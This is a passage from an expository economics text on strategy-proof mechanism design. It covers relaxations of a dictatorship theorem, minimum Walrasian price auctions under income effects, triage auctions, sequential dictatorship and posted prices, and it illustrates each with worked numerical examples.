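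Nakamura's own results are about quasi-linear agents and budgets. If any agent can insist on the status quo, no strategy-proof mechanism can always choose the alternative with the highest total value, leave nobody worse off than under the status quo and avoid an outside subsidy. With n agents, such a mechanism does exist if the designer knows some number r such that the largest possible total gain is either zero or between r(n − 1)/n and r. No information less precise in Nakamura's sense is enough. If the payments must add up to exactly zero, the designer has to know the exact size of any positive gain.

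For example, two neighbours are negotiating a boundary settlement, and a mediator believes that the most they can gain together is between 50 and 100. Each neighbour receives the other's value for the settlement minus 50, or pays if that amount is negative. If the settlement is worth 60 to one and 20 to the other, the first pays 30 and the second receives 10. Each gains 30, and 20 is left over. If the mediator is wrong and the values are 80 and 40, the neighbours still have no reason to lie, but the mediator has to add 20.

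These results suggest that how much a group needs to know to avoid a dictatorship can depend strongly on the number of agents, though they do not show the minimum. With two agents the mediator can be wrong by a factor of two, but with ten agents the largest possible gain has to be between 90 and 100.

### The conditions side by side

| Change to the main theorem | What it allows | Drawback or remark |
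|---|---|---|
| Drop strategy-proofness | Choosing the highest reported total without payments | Agents have a reason to exaggerate |
| Drop onto-ness | VCG between two alternatives, or among more if all types are parallel over them | The excluded alternatives can never win |
| Drop determinism | A coin toss between a dictator and a VCG mechanism for two alternatives | It can choose an alternative that everybody likes less than another |
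| Drop individual rationality | VCG with an extra charge, if all types are parallel with respect to it | An agent may have to pay for her worst alternative |
| Drop no subsidy | VCG with a fixed subsidy, if all types are parallel with respect to it | The group may pay out more than it collects |
| Let two agents always be parallel | VCG between those two | The others have no influence |
| Let the group know each agent's slope for each alternative | VCG with payments adjusted to the slopes | The information must come from outside |
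| Replace onto-ness with Pareto efficiency | Only a dictator who pays nothing | One non-parallel type of one agent is enough |
| Add voluntary participation | Only a dictator who pays nothing | The agents who remain must also have an onto mechanism |
| Drop individual rationality and no subsidy, but let every agent have two slopes | Only a fixed-price dictator | The slopes can be arbitrarily close |

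## When agents care only about their own share: domains where other mechanisms survive

The dictatorship theorem of Ma, Meir and Parkes assumes that an agent's willingness to pay can be any list of non-negative amounts that contains a zero. This makes sense when a town chooses between a school and a park, because people can have any opinion about either. It makes less sense when a group divides goods among its members, because each alternative then specifies who gets what, and most people care only about their own share.

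Suppose three agents compete for one painting. There are three alternatives, one for each possible owner. Agent 1 might pay 10 to own the painting, but she would pay nothing to have it go to agent 2 rather than agent 3. Her willingness to pay can be (10, 0, 0) or (4, 0, 0), but not (0, 6, 10). The proof of the theorem fails at its first step, which needs a type of agent 1 that wants only a given alternative, whatever its price. No such type exists for the alternative in which agent 2 gets the painting.

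Her indifference also makes the agreement condition easier to meet. If the painting costs agent 1 too much, every alternative in which somebody else owns it is a favourite of hers, so the agents' choices only have to be compatible, not identical. Since getting nothing is everybody's worst outcome, individual rationality now means that nobody is worse off than if she got nothing and paid nothing.

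### One object

With a single object, an agent either gets it or does not, so every type is parallel, as with only two alternatives. The generalized VCG mechanism with equal weights becomes the second-price auction, in which the agent with the highest willingness to pay gets the object and pays the second-highest willingness to pay.

The mechanism here remains strategy-proof even with income effects. Suppose an agent with wealth W who pays z has a utility of √(W − z), plus 1 if she owns the painting. If her wealth is 25, she will pay up to 9, because 1 + √16 = √25. If it is 100, she will pay up to 19, because 1 + √81 = √100. If one agent with each level of wealth bids against a quasi-linear agent who values the painting at 12, the richer agent wins and pays 12, which raises her utility from 10 to about 10.4.

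The painting's value to her in money depends on how well off she is. After paying 12 for it, she would want about 19.8 to give it up, and if she had got it for free she would want 21. These amounts don't matter in the auction because her alternative is always to go without the painting and pay nothing, so all that matters is whether the price is above or below 19.

### Several objects, at most one each

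In some markets, each agent can have or wants only one object. Sports leagues usually let a buyer own just one team, and the first British spectrum auction limited each bidder to one licence. Non-parallel types become common when the objects differ. Suppose one painting adds 1 to the richer agent's utility and a better one adds 2. She will pay up to 36 for the better painting, which is 17 more than for the other. But if she could have the other painting for free, she would pay up to 19 to get the better one instead. Anyone who will pay more for an improvement when she is better off fails the parallel test.

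A good mechanism still exists, called the minimum Walrasian price mechanism. Each object has one price, the same for every agent, and getting nothing is free. The prices form a Walrasian equilibrium if every agent can get one of her favourite options at these prices, with no object going to two agents and every unsold object priced at zero. There may be many equilibria, but one always has every price at least as low as in any other, and the mechanism charges those prices. *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences* (Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, 2026) credits Demange and Gale (1985) with showing that these lowest prices exist and that the mechanism is strategy-proof.

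The case of one object shows why the mechanism must use the lowest equilibrium prices. Any price between the second-highest and the highest willingness to pay is an equilibrium price for that object. Charging the lowest of these gives the second-price auction, which is strategy-proof. If the mechanism charged the highest instead, the winner would pay her own bid and so have a reason to understate her willingness to pay.

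For a case with two objects, x and y, let agent 1 be quasi-linear and value x at 30 and y at 20. Agent 3 values either object at 9. Agent 2 has strong income effects, and her preferences come from Kazumura and Serizawa (2016), in *Efficiency and strategy-proofness in object assignment problems with multi-demand preferences*. She likes the three outcomes in each row of this table equally:

| With no object | With x | With y |
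|---|---|---|
| pays 0 | pays 41 | pays 12 |
| receives 1 | pays 9 | pays 10 |
| receives 2 | receives 1 | pays 9 |
| receives 3 | receives 2 | pays 0 |

If both objects are free, agent 2 prefers y. As she becomes worse off, she cares more about x and would pay up to 41 for it.

If either object cost less than 9, all three agents would want an object, but there are only two. When both cost 9, agent 1 wants x, agent 2 wants y, and agent 3 gains nothing by buying. These are the lowest equilibrium prices, so agents 1 and 2 get x and y for 9 each.

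A VCG mechanism that uses willingness to pay would fail here. It would treat agent 2 as quasi-linear with values of 41 and 12, give her x for 19 and give y to agent 1. But agent 2 would prefer y at her price of 9, and she could get it by claiming to care less about x. Agent 1 would face prices of 38 for x and 9 for y, so she would also want y.

The minimum Walrasian price mechanism gives agent 2 the same price list, 19 for x and 9 for y, but gives agent 1 a different one, 9 for x and 10 for y. The equilibrium price of y is 9, but agent 1 would have to pay 10 because she must outbid agent 2, who switches from y to x only when y costs 10. At these prices, agent 1 wants x and agent 2 wants y, so both can have the object they want.

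Agent 2's varying premium causes no problem here because agent 1 can take only one object. Whenever agent 1 gets an object, competition from agent 3 holds the lower of agent 2's two prices at 9, so the only comparison that matters is between x for 9 and y for 10. The difference of 1 between agent 1's prices matches agent 2's premium at those prices. In the group decision, by contrast, agent 1's report could move agent 2 from one premium to another.

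Neither agent is a dictator. If agent 1 valued y at 30.5 instead of 20, she would still get x for 9, but agent 2 would pay 9.5 for y. If agent 1 valued y at more than 31, she would get y for 10, and agent 2 would get x for 9.

With more objects, it is quicker to check the prices by counting. Prices are the lowest equilibrium prices exactly when every set of objects passes two tests. First, the agents whose favourites all lie in the set must not outnumber its objects. Second, if every object in the set has a positive price, the agents with at least one favourite in the set must outnumber its objects. At prices of 10 and 10, for example, only agent 1 has x as a favourite, so the set containing only x fails the second test and these prices are too high.

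### Equal treatment in place of a dictator

Kazumura and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other mechanism will do. They assume at least two different objects, more agents than objects, and at most one object for each agent. The domain contains every type that minds paying, prefers any object to nothing at the same payment, has continuous preferences, and would accept any outcome for enough money. A deterministic mechanism on this domain is the minimum Walrasian price mechanism if and only if it has five properties:

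- It is strategy-proof.
- It is individually rational.
- It never pays an agent.
- It gives every object to somebody (no wastage).
- It leaves two agents with the same type equally well off (equal treatment of equals).

In a group decision, only a fixed-price dictatorship satisfies the first three properties and onto-ness. When agents receive objects instead, only one mechanism satisfies the first three properties and two modest additional ones, and every agent's report can affect its outcome.

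Dropping any one of the four properties allows other mechanisms. Charging the highest equilibrium prices violates only strategy-proofness. Charging a fixed entry fee violates only individual rationality, and paying a fixed entry bonus violates only no subsidy. Never selling anything violates only no wastage.

Without equal treatment, a kind of dictator is possible again. Agent 1 may take her favourite object for free while the others divide the rest at the lowest equilibrium prices. If agent 2 has the same type as agent 1, agent 2 generally ends up worse off. Equal treatment rules this out because two agents cannot own the same object. In a group decision, it would not rule out a full dictator, because anyone who shared the dictator's type would also see her favourite win and pay nothing, ties aside.

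The proof relies on types with large income effects. An earlier result by the same three authors shows that a mechanism with the five properties leaves every agent at least as well off as the minimum Walrasian price mechanism would, so the proof only has to show that nobody pays less than the lowest equilibrium price.

Suppose three agents with different types are each willing to pay 10 for either of two objects, so both prices should be 10, but agent 1 gets x for only 6.

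1. Give agent 1 a new type that will pay up to 7 for x and 12 for y, but prefers x for 6 to y for free. She must still get x for 6, since only a payment to her could make y better. Somebody must get y, say agent 2, who pays 8.
2. Give agent 2 a similar type that will pay up to 9 for y and 12 for x, but prefers y for 8 to x for free. She must still get y for 8. Agent 1 must still get an object, because the lowest equilibrium prices are still 10 and she would rather buy y for 10 than get nothing. So she gets x and pays at most 7.
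3. Now give agent 1 the same type as agent 3, who would pay up to 10 for x. Agent 1 must end up better off than with nothing, because she could report her previous type and get x for at most 7. By equal treatment, agent 3 must also be better off than with nothing.
4. Agents 1 and 3 therefore get the two objects, and agent 2 gets nothing. But the lowest equilibrium prices are still 10, and agent 2 would rather buy x for 10 than get nothing. This contradicts the earlier result.

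The general proof has eleven steps, ten of which establish what is easy to see in this example. Kazumura and colleagues say they have no intuition for the theorem and doubt that a simpler proof exists.

The theorem requires many kinds of income effects. A 2016 paper by Tierney shows that other mechanisms also have the five properties if all types are quasi-linear. The same is true if agents would always pay more for better objects when they are richer, or if the objects are identical. But with a single object, a 2013 result by Sakai already shows that only the second-price auction has the five properties. Adding types removes mechanisms, as in the group decision, but here the remaining mechanism is a good one.

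It is also Pareto efficient. So on this domain, a strategy-proof and individually rational mechanism without subsidies is efficient exactly when it satisfies equal treatment and no wastage. This could matter in practice, because it is easier to check whether a seller has treated two bidders equally than whether an allocation is efficient, and bidders in the United States have sued over unequal treatment.

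A seller may prefer to keep an object rather than sell it cheaply, which violates the no-wastage condition. In *Strategy-Proof Allocation of Objects*, Andersson and Svensson (2018) study which mechanisms that always charge equilibrium prices are strategy-proof, for any number of agents and objects. They let the seller restrict the possible prices and require an unsold object to have the lowest price the restriction permits. Such a mechanism is strategy-proof only if the seller sets a separate, fixed minimum price for each object and charges the lowest equilibrium prices that respect these minimums.

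Strategy-proofness can fail when a restriction links the prices of different objects. Suppose a seller insists that the prices of x and y add up to at least 10. Agent 1 wants only x, agent 2 wants only y, and each would pay up to 8. If both objects are sold, at least one agent pays more than 2. If it is agent 2, she can claim that y is worth only 2 to her. The seller can then sell both objects only by charging 8 for x and 2 for y, so she would pay less by lying.

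### Quasi-linear agents who want several objects

Equilibrium prices stop being strategy-proof when agents want more than one object. Suppose there are two identical items. Agent 1 values one at 10 and two at 18, and agent 2 values one or two at 7. The lowest equilibrium price is 7, so agent 1 buys both for 14 and has a utility of 4. If she claims that a second item is worth nothing to her, the price falls to zero and she gets one item, with a utility of 10. *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (2013) credits Gul and Stacchetti with showing that truthful reporting is generally not an equilibrium in such markets. The exceptions are agents who want only one object and agents who value each object independently of the others they get.

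The VCG mechanism still works for quasi-linear agents. In the example, it charges agent 1 nothing for one item and 7 for two, so she honestly asks for both. But when agents care only about their own share of the goods, Roberts' theorem no longer guarantees that every strategy-proof mechanism is an affine maximizer. Its proof uses valuations in which every agent values two alternatives highly and all the others very little. An agent can't have such a valuation if other alternatives give her the same share as one of those two.

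Combinatorial auctions sell several different objects to bidders who may want any combination of them. Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan (2003), in *Towards a characterization of truthful combinatorial auctions*, show that strategy-proof combinatorial auctions must be "almost affine maximizers" if they satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition requires, roughly, that the choice between two allocations depend only on the bidders' values for those two. When values are unrestricted, the condition can be assumed without loss of generality, which gives another proof of Roberts' theorem.

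Assuming the condition also loses no generality when there are two bidders and the auction must sell everything. Whatever one bidder does not get then goes to the other, so different allocations give each bidder different shares, as in a group decision. Lavi and colleagues add that reasonable mechanisms satisfying the condition are as hard to compute as the best allocation. A reasonable auction that runs fast with many objects would therefore have to violate it.

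Dobzinski and Nisan (2010), in *Multi-Unit Auctions*, show what can happen if the auctioneer may keep some items. They had expected to find only affine maximizers but discovered what they call triage auctions. In the simplest version, two bidders compete for two identical items and have equal weight. Each bidder's prices start from the VCG prices, with two exceptions that depend on a threshold, say 80%:

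- If the other bidder values one item at less than 20% of her value for two, one item costs 80% of her value for two. This is less than the VCG price.
- If the other bidder values one item at more than 80% of her value for two, two items cost her value for one divided by 0.8. The price of one item rises by the same amount.

Here is an example in which both exceptions apply:

| | Value of one | Value of two | Price of one | Price of two |
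|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.125 | 10.625 |
| Agent 2 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | 10 |

Agent 2 buys one item for 8. Agent 1 buys nothing, and one item remains unsold. The VCG mechanism would have sold both items to agent 1 for 9.

The auction is strategy-proof because neither agent can influence her own prices. The two agents never want more than two items between them, though this takes some proof. The total value is always at least 80% of the highest possible total, and here it is 8.5 out of 10. Raising the threshold toward 100% brings the auction as close to the maximum as the designer wants, and at exactly 100% it becomes the VCG mechanism.

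No affine maximizer makes the choice in the table. Both agents would value the unsold item, so only a constant in favour of keeping it could explain the outcome. But if we multiply all the values by a large enough number, the value of the item outweighs any fixed constant, and the item still goes unsold because the prices grow by the same factor.

This freedom is limited. An auction is scalable if the units in which people state their values make no difference, as here. Dobzinski and Nisan prove that, for two items and two bidders, triage auctions are the only scalable strategy-proof auctions that always achieve more than half of the highest possible total value. With more items, any such auction must choose by a weighted sum whenever one item alone is worth nothing to either bidder and the second-to-last item adds nothing. This rules out fast auctions of this kind when there are many items.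 Dobzinski and Nisan suspect the results hold without scalability but could not prove it.

### Efficiency when agents want several objects

The VCG mechanism works for quasi-linear agents who want several objects, and the minimum Walrasian price mechanism works with income effects when every agent wants only one. Kazumura and Serizawa show that there may be no satisfactory mechanism when agents have income effects and some want several objects. Suppose there are more agents than objects and the domain contains all types that want only one object. If one agent may also have a single type that always wants more objects, no mechanism is strategy-proof, individually rational and Pareto efficient while paying nothing to agents who get no objects.

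To see why, suppose agents 2 and 3 are the same as in the example with x and y, but agent 1 is now quasi-linear and values x at 20, y at 18 and both at 40. When every agent wants only one object, the minimum Walrasian price mechanism is the only one that meets all the requirements, and it offers x to agent 1 for 9 and y for 10. Her price list cannot depend on her own report, so she faces the same two prices when she wants both objects.

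Agent 2 must get something. If she got nothing, she would pay 41 for x, which is more than enough to compensate whoever has it, even if agent 1 had to give up both objects. So agent 1 cannot have both, and agent 1 takes x for 9. Agent 2 gets y and pays at most 12, so the seller collects at most 21 from the two of them. But agent 1 would pay 20 more to have y as well, and agent 2 would be at least as happy with no object if she received 3. The seller would then collect 29 − 3 = 26 with nobody worse off, so the outcome is not efficient.

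This impossibility depends on requiring Pareto efficiency. Without that requirement, the seller could limit every agent to one object and charge the lowest equilibrium prices, and the mechanism would still be strategy-proof. The seller could also sort the objects into fixed bundles and sell each agent at most one bundle. Kazumura and colleagues report a 2025 result by Shinozaki and Serizawa that only such a mechanism is strategy-proof, treats equals equally, pays no subsidies and is efficient in a more limited sense.

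### Taking turns when money is not available

Efficiency is more restrictive when agents cannot pay freely. A hospital may have to divide shifts, administrative work and support staff among its doctors with little or no money to compensate them. Erlanson and Szwagrzak (2014), in *Strategy-proof package assignment*, describe sequential dictatorship as "essentially the only" strategy-proof and efficient mechanism for such problems. One agent takes the package she likes best, the next takes the best of what is left, and so on. No single agent decides for everyone, as the dictator in a group decision does, but the last agents to choose may get very little.

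Again, efficiency is the condition to relax. Erlanson and Szwagrzak assume that each agent has an ideal package and likes packages less as they move away from it. In place of efficiency, they require only that everybody gets her ideal package whenever this is possible. They add two further conditions:

- If some agents leave with their shares, the mechanism would divide what remains among the others in the same way as before.
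- If there is more of everything to divide, nobody gets less of anything.

Many strategy-proof mechanisms then exist, including strongly egalitarian ones. Each maximizes a sum of concave functions, one for each agent and resource, subject to constraints derived from efficiency.

Suppose three doctors must share 20 hours of work and would ideally do 4, 8 and 12 hours. Minimizing the sum of the squared hours, without giving anyone more than she wants, gives them 4, 8 and 8. A doctor who gets her ideal has nothing to gain by lying. The third doctor wants more than 8 hours, but asking for more changes nothing, and asking for less can only reduce her share. With a single resource, this division is also efficient, so efficiency becomes so restrictive only when several resources are combined.

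### Posted prices between a buyer and a seller

In trade between two people, fixed prices reappear even if both have quasi-linear preferences. Suppose a seller's cost is 40 and a buyer's value is 70. Under the VCG mechanism, the buyer pays the seller's cost and the seller receives the buyer's value, so both report honestly and the trade takes place. But someone else has to cover the difference of 30. The two could also agree to report a cost of 0 and a value of 1,000, and split a subsidy of 1,000.

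A natural remedy is budget balance, which requires the seller to receive exactly what the buyer pays. For a single good, a 1987 paper by Hagerty and Rogerson shows that strategy-proofness, individual rationality and budget balance leave only posted prices, where an outsider names a price and the trade takes place if both accept. Under strategy-proofness, each trader's price can depend only on the other's report. Budget balance makes the two prices equal, so the price cannot depend on either report. A posted price of 50 allows the trade in the example, but a price of 80 blocks it, even though the buyer values the good at 30 more than it costs the seller.

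*Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* (Hagen and Hernando-Veciana, 2021) extends this result to deterministic mechanisms for several goods. An outsider must fix a bundle, such as a table with four chairs, and a price for it. The seller and the buyer each say how many bundles they want to trade, and they trade the smaller number. The trader who names the smaller number gets what she wants. The other trader could only reduce the number further, which would make her worse off.

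They also replace budget balance with collusion-proofness, which means the buyer and seller cannot jointly misreport so that one gains and the other does not lose. The buyer's and seller's prices can then differ, and the bundles don't have to be multiples of each other, but all prices must still be fixed in advance. This version also requires that the buyer never gets goods for free. Otherwise, the seller could be a dictator who picks from a fixed list while the buyer pays nothing.

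The results need buyers and sellers for whom the value or cost of one good can depend on the others. If it never does, the two can trade each good separately at a fixed price, say 60 for a table and 20 for a lamp, whenever both gain from trading that good. This mechanism is strategy-proof, although "the table alone" and "the lamp alone" are not multiples of a common bundle. It is no longer strategy-proof if a buyer values the table at 70, the lamp at 30 and both at 85. She gains 10 from buying either one but only 5 from buying both, so whether she should ask for the lamp depends on whether the seller will sell the table.
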